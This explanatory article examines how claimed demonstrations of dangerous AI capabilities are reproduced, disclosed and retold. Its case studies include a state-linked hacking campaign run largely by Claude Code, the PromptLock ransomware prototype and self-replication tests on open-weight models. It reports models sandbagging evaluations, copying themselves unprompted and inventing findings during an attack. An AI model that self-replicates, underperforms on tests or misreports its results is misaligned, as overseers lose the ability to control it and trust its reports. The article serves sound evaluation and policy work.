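# Reproducing and disclosing claimed demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities

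## What a dangerous-capability demonstration is and why its details are withheld

A dangerous-capability demonstration is a test or an observed event that someone offers as proof that an AI system has a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to another machine, breaking into software or helping a novice with hazardous biological work. Some demonstrations are experiments that developers, government institutes or academic researchers run. Others are incidents that a company discovers while investigating how people use its product.

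A threat assessment is a document that judges how serious a danger is, often by citing demonstrations. Examples include intelligence estimates, companies' reports on misuse, government evaluations and the risk sections of system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research prepared with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that companies and governments rely partly on capability tests when they decide whether to release a model. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A later document that cites this episode as proof that AI helps novices build such weapons overstates the finding, because failing to rule out a danger is weaker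 than demonstrating it.

### Four claims about one danger

Much of the confusion over demonstrations comes from failing to distinguish four claims. For example, a researcher may claim that a system can break into software in a test, that it tends to do so without being asked, that it helps people do so, or that somebody has already used it to do so.

Bengio and colleagues define an AI system's capabilities as the tasks it can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a system that breaks into a program with known flaws on an isolated, undefended network may still fail against a defended one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and separates competence (having the ability) from performance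 (displaying it successfully). A single success therefore shows that success is possible but not how reliable the system is, and a single failure may be a poor attempt by a competent system. Even an unreliable system may be dangerous, since an attacker who can easily retry may need only one success.

A model's propensity is what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous tools. Under standard tests, OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini had low propensity scores of 2.2% and 7.8%. Among models with such low scores, propensity rose as high as 59.3% when the researchers put the models under pressure and removed the obvious signs of risk. They also found that a model's general capability had little to do with its propensity to act unsafely. Propensity is hard to measure separately from capability. According to *Capabilities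 Ain't All You Need* (2026), existing propensity tests often mix tendency with ability, or with refusal, when the test situations differ in difficulty, so a model that never attacks because it does not know how will look well behaved.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. An uplift study compares people who have the system with people who have a baseline, such as internet access. Suppose 30% of novices complete a laboratory exercise using the internet and 35% complete it with an AI system as well. The uplift is five percentage points, however expert the system's answers look. Studies of the most serious dangers also have to measure a substitute for the dangerous act. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of biological weapons, where testers can't observe whether an amateur with AI could build one but can check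 whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on part of the process. Such a study does not test whether the exam result predicts the ability to build a weapon.

Claims of actual use rest on account records, traces left on victims' machines and investigators' reconstructions, and usually involve no controlled test. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, malicious actors and state-associated groups are using AI tools to assist in cyber operations, but "assist" does not specify how much the tools contributed.

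None of these claims implies the others. A system may break into a program when told to but never do so unasked, or it may try unasked and lack the skill to finish. A system that can't complete an attack on its own may still save a skilled attacker several days of work. A criminal may also use a chatbot in a break-in without getting any uplift from it, if he would have managed the break-in anyway.

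### What exactly was tested

A result is specific to the model tested, the software it ran in and the effort the testers made. The *model version* is the exact trained model that the testers ran. A product name may not identify it, because a preview that a laboratory received in March may behave differently from the model sold under the same name in June. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts, such as a program that lets the model use a calculator. *Elicitation* is the testers' effort to get the model's best performance, for instance by allowing ten attempts at a task instead of one. A *refusal* occurs when a model declines a request, such as a user's request for attack code.

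A low score is hard to interpret because it depends on elicitation. If a capability is what a system would do when it tried, testers have to make sure that it did try. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models performed below their ability during evaluations, known as sandbagging. A weak scaffold or a badly worded instruction can also lower a score, even if the model isn't sandbagging.

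A model that declines a task has shown neither ability nor inability, so *FUSE* (2026) measures knowledge, resistance to misuse and harmfulness of answers separately. Knowledge alone overstates risk, since a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to give them, while resistance alone understates it, since a model may refuse most requests and give usable help on the few it answers. Harmfulness alone is also inadequate, because testers can score it only on the answers the model gave. Knowledge is an ability estimate on a log-odds scale, whereas resistance and harmfulness are scores against a marking scheme. Adding them into a single "dangerousness" figure would produce a meaningless number, so the framework compares models on one measure at a time.

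### Kinds of second test

When somebody doubts a demonstration, the natural response is to test it again. Computer scientists distinguish three ways of doing this. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results another team has confirmed. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) calls a result reproduced when a different team obtains it with the same experimental setup, and replicated when a different team obtains it with a different setup. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) defines repeatability, in which the original team obtains its own result again. ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 to match usage in other sciences, so a computing paper from 2019 and one from 2021 may use the same word in opposite senses.

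In AI safety, "replication" is also easily confused with self-replication, in which an AI system starts a working copy of itself on another machine, so *reproduction* is the safer general word for any second test meant to check a claimed demonstration. A *rerun* is a reproduction that uses the original model, task, tools and scoring. An *independent rebuild* is a reproduction in which another team works from a description of the original and uses its own task, tools or model.

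| Team | Setup | ACM's term since 2020 | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Same | Repeatability | Rerun |
| New | Same | Reproduced | Rerun by an outside team |
| New | Different | Replicated | Independent rebuild |

The match in the last row is loose. ACM requires the new team to develop its materials completely independently, whereas a team doing an independent rebuild may keep the original model and change only the task.

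Rerunning a test with the original materials can expose a lucky result or a careless report, but not a fault in the test itself. If the scoring program counts a harmless file as a successful break-in, every rerun will count it too. For this reason, ACM called confirmation with the original team's materials a weak form of reproducibility, though still an important first step. A successful independent rebuild is stronger evidence because the finding no longer depends on one team's materials. If the rebuild fails, the original claim may be wrong or the new team's scaffold may be worse, and the less detailed the published description, the harder it is to tell which.

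The numbers also don't have to match exactly. ACM asks for agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, such that the main claims still hold despite any differences. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score is roughly 74% to 89%, so a second test that came out at 87% would give no reason to doubt the first.

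Outside teams often cannot rerun a demonstration. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones, and training a comparable model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Without the developer's cooperation, outside teams may only be able to check the claim by rebuilding the demonstration on a different model.

### Why evaluators withhold the details

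Evaluators have good reason to withhold much of what a second team needs to reproduce a demonstration. The AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators by default disclose the model version, its settings, the prompts, the scoring method and the limits of the result, in enough detail for others to repeat the test where feasible. But a test of weapons knowledge may need questions paired with correct, detailed answers on how to make weapons. The network also says that a full account of how testers got past a model's refusals would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". It therefore advises evaluators to vary the detail with the audience, and to describe such material to the public rather than publish it.

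This conflict is usually called an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his subtypes apply to demonstrations. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, and Bostrom observed that merely showing something to be possible can make others more likely to attempt it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent option among many, even if every fact about it is already public.

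Redaction alone addresses only some of these hazards. Removing the prompts and outputs from a report on AI-assisted hacking reduces the data hazard, but the headline that a named system can do this still conveys the idea and draws attention to it. Conspicuous secrecy may add to the hazard, since Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His paper catalogues such harms but expressly leaves aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. He also thought that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. An information hazard is therefore a reason to weigh disclosure, but it does not by itself settle whether to disclose.

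The definition covers only true information. If a system never did what its testers claim, an attacker would learn little from the method they report, and secrecy mainly protects the testers from correction. Some test material, such as an answer key about weapons, is dangerous even if the model failed the test, but a reader who sees only a redacted summary cannot tell which situation applies.

Evaluators and developers also have other reasons to withhold details. Once a test set is public, developers may train later models on it, deliberately or by accident, and the test then stops measuring anything useful. The AAIMES Network recommends holding back part of a test set for this reason. Bengio and colleagues add that commercial considerations make it difficult for companies to share their risk assessments. Outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction was made for safety or for convenience. Bostrom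 noted that policies of secrecy have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on them.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to check, which they call an "evidential inversion". In their ranking, ordinary machine-learning results come with code, trained models and fixed test sets, while summaries of expert attempts to extract help with weapons usually come as prose, almost never with the test protocol or the reasoning behind the danger threshold. The ranking is a judgement made in a position paper, which mainly targets developers' assurances that a model is safe enough. The missing protocol would matter just as much to someone reading a claim that a model is dangerous.

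### False alarm and missed danger

A reader who cannot check a claim may believe in a danger that is absent or much smaller than claimed (a *false alarm*) or dismiss one that is real (a *missed danger*). Both errors have consequences for governments. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

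Readers can't make up for missing evidence by being cautious or sceptical, because either attitude reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Suppose 100 demonstrations are announced, 60 sound and 40 flawed, and the public summaries don't show which are which. A reader who believes them all accepts 40 false alarms, one who dismisses them all misses 60 dangers, and one who believes half at random can expect 20 false alarms and 30 missed dangers. If that last reader saw enough of the underlying record to judge nine in ten claims correctly, whether sound or flawed, the expected errors would fall to 4 false alarms and 6 missed dangers. These figures are invented, but whenever the details help separate good tests from bad, withholding them leaves such a reader more exposed to both errors.

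The details matter because the faults that cause false alarms and missed dangers usually can't be seen in a summary. False alarms can occur when a model uses shortcuts to raise its score on a multiple-choice test, a team publishes its one success and omits forty failures, or a human corrects the system's mistakes partway through without reporting it. Dangers can be missed when testers elicit a capability poorly, mistake refusals for inability, or test a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test.

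Reassuring results need as much documentation as alarming ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If a developer announces that its testers found no dangerous capability, that finding is only as reliable as their search, so readers need to know which version of the model the testers used, what tools they gave it and how many attempts they allowed. The same paper warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, so evidence of a thorough search may be among the first things testers withhold.

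## How threat assessments report claimed demonstrations

People who write threat assessments have seldom run the tests they cite. They usually work from a company's report, or from a press article or database entry about it, and each retelling tends to be shorter than the last. Writers often cut details that a reader would need to judge the claim, such as the conditions under which the system succeeded, how many attempts it took and who checked the result.

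Compiling such reports can also make them look more certain than they were. In a table of cyber threats, Bengio and colleagues group several companies' statements about phishing and deepfakes under the words "Confirmed use of AI systems in real operations". Some of those statements are outright claims that AI was used, but in another a company says only that a rise in attacks "may reflect adversaries' increasing use of AI", which is a guess at the cause.

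### Likelihood, confidence and sources

Intelligence agencies often report claims that their readers cannot check, and they have formal rules for doing so. The main American rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

The directive separates two kinds of uncertainty. *Likelihood* is how probable an event is. *Confidence* is how good the basis for the judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. An analyst who has only one anonymous tip may think an attack very likely and still have low confidence in that judgement. For likelihood, ODNI requires analysts to choose from a fixed list of terms:

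| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

British government analysts use a similar scale, the probability yardstick, on which "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%.

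ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A reader could easily take "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that the attack is nearly certain. Analysts can avoid this by using two sentences: "The group was very likely state-sponsored. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests on one company's account logs."

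The second sentence also gives a reason, which matters as much as the confidence level. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring evaluations of how well intelligence products express uncertainty, and under the 2007 version of the directive, analysts had to explain the basis for their confidence.

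Analysts must also describe their sources. The factors ODNI lists include a source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information and the chance of deliberate deception. An AI developer has access that nobody else has, because only it can see its own usage logs, but it also has a commercial interest in how dangerous or well guarded its product appears. ODNI also requires analysts to separate information from judgement, consider other explanations and make clear when a judgement has changed. According to *Show Your Work*, a pangearesearch article on intelligence sourcing, a companion directive instructs them to cite "the most original source" in usable form. An analyst who has read only a news story about a government report should therefore find the report itself.

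These rules bind US intelligence agencies but not companies that use the same vocabulary, as Anthropic did when it reported a hacking campaign in 2025.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what it judged to be an espionage operation using its Claude models. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), it attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic validated "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over ten days the company banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

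The central claim was that the AI had worked largely on its own. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did the rest inside a framework the attackers had built. Anthropic estimated that Claude Code did 80–90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented cyberattack that an AI system had carried out largely without human intervention at scale.

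Anthropic based the figure on the pace, volume and pattern of activity. At its peak the operation sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second. Far more data went into the model than text came out, which Anthropic took as proof that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. These patterns are good evidence of automation, since a person could not type several requests a second, but they are not enough to calculate a percentage.

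Anthropic gave Claude's share of the work as a percentage but did not define the unit. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours on a stage of the attack and the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, the times were two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time in these examples would be between 86% and 99%. Its share would be far lower if measured by important decisions, because people picked the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

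Neither measure includes the work of building the framework, which testers would call the scaffold. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the operation (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He also estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people, which is an estimate of uplift made without a comparison group.

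Anthropic also corrected the request rate in the web summary that accompanied the full report. It first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, and a day later changed this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. The first version overstated the rate by a factor of at least hundreds, and the rate was a main piece of evidence for the claim that the AI acted autonomously.

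Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to hold passwords that did not work. A log entry in which Claude reports a successful break-in is therefore weak evidence that one occurred. Anthropic did not explain how it validated the handful of intrusions it counted, and it named no victims. Its investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data, without describing how they checked the output.

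### The missing indicators

An *indicator of compromise* is a trace of an attack that other defenders can search for, such as the address of a server the attackers used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Anthropic's report contained none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools already detect. In a post quoted by The Stack, a security specialist who writes under the name djnn said such reports normally include domain names, file fingerprints, the origins and dates of phishing emails, and the tools the attackers used. Anthropic's report mentioned network scanners and password crackers but didn't name any products.

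Others attacked the company's motives, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open-source models regulated out of existence. A source with a stake in the outcome deserves closer checking, but a motive to exaggerate does not show that the attack was invented.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and other organisations with which it had information-sharing agreements. It was "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public", he told CyberScoop, which quotes no further reason. One plausible reason is that attackers can learn from published indicators which servers to abandon, and another is that the indicators can help outsiders identify a victim. But nobody can learn how to break into a network from a server address, so the usual information-hazard argument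 for withholding details is weak here.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened and where the model had failed. She suggested that material such as prompts and code samples would help. A count of human interventions or failed attempts would have been better evidence of the AI's autonomy than any list of server addresses, and unlike working prompts, it could not serve the next attacker as instructions.

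Public indicators would have settled only part of the dispute. A match in a victim's records could confirm an intrusion, but not whether Claude or a person had directed it. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity published indicators for another group that it suspected of using language models, and conceded that no single piece of data could prove the use of AI. According to The Stack, Volexity inferred it from the tempo and variety of the campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions. Volexity could examine the attacks but not the attackers' chatbot accounts, whereas Anthropic could see only the use of Claude. Confirming both the intrusion and the AI's part in it would require both kinds of record.

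The attribution to China is even harder to assess. Anthropic stated "high confidence" without publishing the basis for it. Klein later told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, that the targets suited the Ministry of State Security, and that the operators worked office hours and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said he could not reveal everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it had private ones, and suggested that the attackers had wanted to be noticed. Her explanation is speculative, but ODNI's rules would have required an analyst to discuss such alternatives.

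### How the claim changed in retelling

Within months the campaign had entries in two reference works that security analysts consult. One is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the other is Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, a page in an encyclopaedia of malware and hacking groups. Bengio and colleagues also cited it in February 2026. The versions differ on almost every point that matters:

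| Account | What the AI did | Targets | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full report | 80–90% of tactical work | About 30 targeted, a handful breached | Chinese state-sponsored group |
| Anthropic, web summary | 80–90% of the campaign | About 30 targeted, a small number breached | Chinese state-sponsored group, "high confidence" |
| CyberScoop | Much of the work, under constant human review | At least 30 breached | Chinese state-sponsored group |
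| MITRE ATT&CK | Operations with minimal human involvement | Operations at about 30 entities | Likely China nexus |
| Malpedia | Work that significantly reduced human involvement | About 30 targeted | Chinese state-sponsored group |
| Bengio and colleagues | 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion | Not given | A threat actor |

"Tactical work" excludes choosing targets and, on a natural reading, building the framework, both of which "the campaign" seems to include. The wording changed between two documents that Anthropic released together, before any outsider had repeated the figure.

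Some reports also fail to separate attempted breaches from successful ones. CyberScoop's article is sceptical about autonomy, but it opens with the statement that Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches, which counts every attempt as a success. If "a handful" of successful breaches meant five, the attackers succeeded against about one target in six. MITRE's summary could be misread in the same way, because it refers to theft of data and other operations "at approximately 30 entities".

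Repetition can also look like corroboration. MITRE's entry lists 26 techniques, all citing the same reference. Most are ordinary, such as scanning networks and using stolen passwords, so the list records little of what was supposed to be new about the attack. Anthropic argued in 2026 that MITRE's catalogue still lacked terms for AI that links the stages of an attack without human help. Malpedia's page adds that the campaign lasted 18 months and focused on military and energy-related data, but neither detail appears in Anthropic's report.

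In the body of their chapter on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues write that "one AI developer reported" that a threat actor had automated 80–90% of the effort. In the box of key information at the head of the chapter, which a busy official is more likely to read, they leave out the developer and present the incident as fact, with humans "intervening only at critical decision points". Later in the chapter, they caution that evidence of attackers adopting AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

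ComplexDiscovery's article on the 2026 report, written for cybersecurity and legal-discovery professionals, was less accurate than the report. It said that developers' analyses "confirm" state-linked groups' use of AI, where Bengio and colleagues had written "indicate". It then described the 80–90% case without naming the developer and added that Anthropic had "separately" identified an espionage campaign. These are almost certainly the same case, so a reader would count one incident twice.

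### Anthropic's 2026 evidence

Anthropic's next major account of misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), disclosed much more. Published in September, it covers December 2025 to August 2026 and gives indicators such as server addresses, domains or Telegram groups for most of its hacking cases. It also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story that WDBO carried. Some cases have outside support. Anthropic noted that its attribution of one espionage group to Russia was consistent with public reporting, and that Microsoft had published a report in July on the same method of stealing data through hotel networks.

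None of this applies to GTG-1002. Anthropic mentioned the 2025 operation only in passing, as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", and gave no new indicators, victims or outside findings. The phrase is weaker than "high confidence" and omits China. The change may only reflect loose drafting, but ODNI's rules would require an intelligence analyst to explain it.

The report makes the original claim more plausible. Anthropic wrote that the operating model of 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and it described thefts from several victims that ran for hours or days with minimal human input. In February Bengio and colleagues had written that nobody had yet reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Even in the September cases, people chose the targets and reviewed the results, and some of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which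 a human directed every step. These later cases also come from Anthropic, so they are not an independent check on its earlier account.

### PromptLock

GTG-1002 was a reported attack without public indicators. A few months earlier, software called PromptLock had caused alarm although it had not been used in an attack. Researchers at the security company ESET found it in late August 2025 on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. PromptLock was ransomware, which locks a victim's files for extortion, and it used a language model to write its own scripts as it ran. ESET (2025) announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware and published indicators for it, the fingerprints of seven files.

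A team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering had built the software, which it called "Ransomware 3.0", to show that language models could run a complete ransomware attack. The researchers had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal during testing, as Infosecurity Magazine explained in an update to its original story, and ESET had found it without knowing where it came from. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that ESET learned of the software's origin two days after announcing its discovery. ESET added the information to its post on 3 September, about a week after the announcement.

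Later accounts often describe the episode as a false report of ransomware "in the wild", meaning in use by criminals. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* attributes that claim to ESET. But ESET had called PromptLock a proof of concept in a press release of 27 August, before the correction, and its researchers' post states that they had not seen it in actual attacks. The problem was the release's emphasis, since it opened by describing ransomware that used AI "to execute attacks" and left the caveat to its fifth point. ESET did not know who had made the software, and some who repeated the story left out its statement that nobody had been attacked.

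National bodies also repeated the story. ThaiCERT's *PromptLock*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, kept the caveat that the code was a proof of concept, but stated that the malware worked by "prompt injection", a technique for hiding hostile instructions in material that an AI system reads. ESET had instead described malware that carries its own fixed prompts. A defender who followed the Thai notice might look for attacks on the organisation's AI tools and overlook the malicious program.

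Accounts of which model was used also changed. ESET reported that PromptLock ran gpt-oss-20b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, on a local machine. By November, CyberScoop was describing the New York team's model as a publicly available version of ChatGPT. The difference affects what defenders can do. Bengio and colleagues point out that a provider can disrupt malware that depends on a hosted AI service by suspending the attacker's account. That option isn't available when the model runs locally.

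ESET updated its post but stood by its description of the samples as the first known AI-powered ransomware. That description is defensible as a claim about what the code was designed to do, but it does not show that criminals used it. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program will not work outside a laboratory. CyberScoop reported that the university team withheld scripts, the requests sent to the model and data on the program's behaviour because it feared that attackers would use them. Outsiders could therefore examine the samples but not fully repeat the team's evaluation.

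*NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, is short but gets the essentials right. It names the university, calls the software a prototype and notes that it caused no harm.

### A graded wording for claims

Both cases would have been easier to follow if each writer had said how thoroughly anyone outside the original team had checked the claim, if at all. The scale below is this reference's synthesis, not an established standard.

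| Grade | When a writer may use it |
|---|---|
| Asserted | Only the claimant has vouched publicly for the evidence |
| Shown to named reviewers | Outsiders whom the writer can name have examined the underlying evidence |
| Rerun by others | An outside team has obtained the result in a rerun |
| Rebuilt by others | An outside team has obtained the result in an independent rebuild |
| Observed in use | Someone other than the claimant has found traces of the system's use outside a test |

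A criminal may use a system before any laboratory tests it, so a claim can be graded "observed in use" even if no one has rerun or rebuilt a demonstration. Different claims about the same incident may need different grades. A claim's grade does not rise when more databases repeat it.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 broke into several organisations | Asserted | Anthropic shared indicators privately but did not name the recipients |
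| AI did 80–90% of the tactical work | Asserted | The logs and the method of counting are private |
| The Chinese state sponsored the group | Asserted | Anthropic withheld part of the evidence |
| PromptLock's code uses a language model to write ransomware scripts | Shown to named reviewers | ESET analysed samples that it had found for itself |
| Criminals used PromptLock | None | Neither ESET nor the university team claims this |

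For GTG-1002, a threat assessment could read: "Anthropic asserts that attackers used Claude for 80–90% of the tactical work in a campaign against about 30 organisations and breached a handful of them. No named outside party has published a check of that share." For PromptLock, it could read: "University researchers built prototype ransomware in which a language model writes the scripts, and ESET has examined samples. Neither has reported its use in an attack." Separate statements of likelihood and confidence could follow each assessment.

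Further evidence could change these grades. If a victim or a named security firm published matching traces, the GTG-1002 intrusions would become "observed in use", but the 80–90% figure would remain "asserted" until outside reviewers had seen the logs and the counting rule. PromptLock could become "rerun by others" if the university gave another team the scripts and model requests it has withheld. It could become "rebuilt by others" without that material if a team wrote its own version from the published description.

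## Defining the task and counting the runs: tests of AI self-replication

A second test reruns or rebuilds a demonstration only if it sets the same task and uses the same rule for success. Tests of self-replication seldom meet this condition. Since December 2024, several teams have published self-replication rates for AI systems ranging from 0% to 100%, but they gave their systems different amounts of help and counted different things as a copy.

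A working copy of an AI system needs the model's *weights* (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds), a program that runs them, and usually a scaffold. Outsiders can test full self-replication only with *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and cannot access their own weights.

### What each team asked for

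The debate began with *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai. The researchers gave two open-weight models a scaffold and told each to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five of ten, and neither model ever refused. These trials tested only copying within the same computer. The team also reported an earlier success in copying between two networked computers but did not say how many attempts it made.

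A larger study by Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 systems ten times each. Each system ran in one container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer, and had to start a copy of itself in another container on the same physical server. The instructions included the address and passkey for requesting the second container, so the system did not have to break into anything. A trial succeeded if the model and its scaffold were both running in the new container within a time limit and the copy answered a greeting from a tester.

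Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, which readers can easily mistake for a success rate of about a third. The rates that Pan and colleagues quote for individual systems include 70% for Qwen2.5-32B and 30% for the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. The paper gives the number of successful systems as 11 in the abstract and results but nine in the discussion.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench in 2025. The benchmark tests self-replication through separately scored sub-tasks rather than a single task. According to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, it covers four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting the model up on new hardware and keeping it running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task families, but the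 score was "pass@10", the chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published their own test in May 2026, which added a break-in. The system had to find a flaw in a deliberately vulnerable web application, take control of the server behind it, copy a model there and get it running. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests. The copy did not have to attack another server, and the researchers scored that step separately.

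| Test | What the system started with | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan, December 2024 | Its own files and the computer it ran on | A separate, working copy on the same computer |
| Fudan, March 2025 | Its own files and a passkey to a second container | Model and scaffold both running there, and a reply to a greeting |
| RepliBench, 2025 | Varied by sub-task | Completing that sub-task |
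| Palisade, May 2026 | A model's files and the address of a vulnerable server | A copied model answering requests on that server |

None of these tests is a rerun of another, so their success rates are not directly comparable. The drop from 70% for Qwen2.5-32B at Fudan in 2025 to 19% for the much larger Qwen3.5-122B at Palisade a year later does not show that models got worse, because Palisade's figure includes runs that failed before any copying began. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the server in 30 runs and produced a working copy in nine of them (30%). Qwen3.6-27B took full control in 28 runs and produced a working copy in 16 (57%). These rates are more comparable with Fudan's, although the models, scaffolds and instructions still differ.

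RepliBench scores are even harder to compare with the others. If attempts are independent, a system that succeeds in only 7% of them has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten, so it can score above 50% under pass@10 even though it nearly always fails. Success on individual steps is also weak evidence that a system can complete the whole task. A system that manages each of four steps 80% of the time will complete all four only 41% of the time, again assuming independence. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that models with 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights) or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when putting them together.

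Other researchers have tested whether systems copy themselves without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gave systems routine maintenance work on a group of servers, never mentioned replication, and watched whether they started copies when the servers came under heavy load. In a similar test, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reported a 100% self-replication rate for Qwen2.5-72B. This rate measures propensity, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 90% that Fudan recorded after directly ordering the same model to replicate. A threat assessment that quoted both as "self-replication rates" would conflate two different measures. *SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, uses graded levels of replication and persistence instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so writers at least have to say which level a system reached.

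### Fudan's "red line" and the companies' negative results

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on related tasks and reported that the models failed. Pan and colleagues at Fudan claimed to have followed the same protocol and got the opposite result with weaker models. They suspected that the companies had not elicited their models' full ability, but could not check because the companies had published too little about their scaffolds. They complained that this made the evaluations less transparent and hard to reproduce.

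The complaint is fair, since a reader who doesn't know what tools a model had can't tell whether a failure was due to the model or the scaffold. Fudan published its scaffold, task wording and procedure in detail, so another team could rerun its test.

Fudan changed the task as well as the scaffold, so the missing details do not show that the companies were wrong. One of OpenAI's tasks was to set up Mistral 7B, an unrelated open-weight model, and another involved a server that took authentication through the Bitcoin network. Fudan's systems copied themselves from a folder that already held scripts for starting the model. Fudan also prompted its systems to plan three steps ahead and to list what was still missing at each step. Pan and colleagues call the scaffold generic, but *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, Fudan University's web page for the project, describes it as "optimized"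 to draw out as much capability as possible. A scaffold can be both, but a test that uses an optimised one does not closely fit the description "the same evaluation protocol".

Fudan had a good reason to use open-weight models, because a copy of a system that relies on OpenAI's servers would stop working when OpenAI shut them down. This reason does not apply to the companies' tasks, since a GPT model can try to install Mistral 7B without having its own weights. Running OpenAI's model on OpenAI's task in Fudan's scaffold would have shown whether the scaffold explained the difference.

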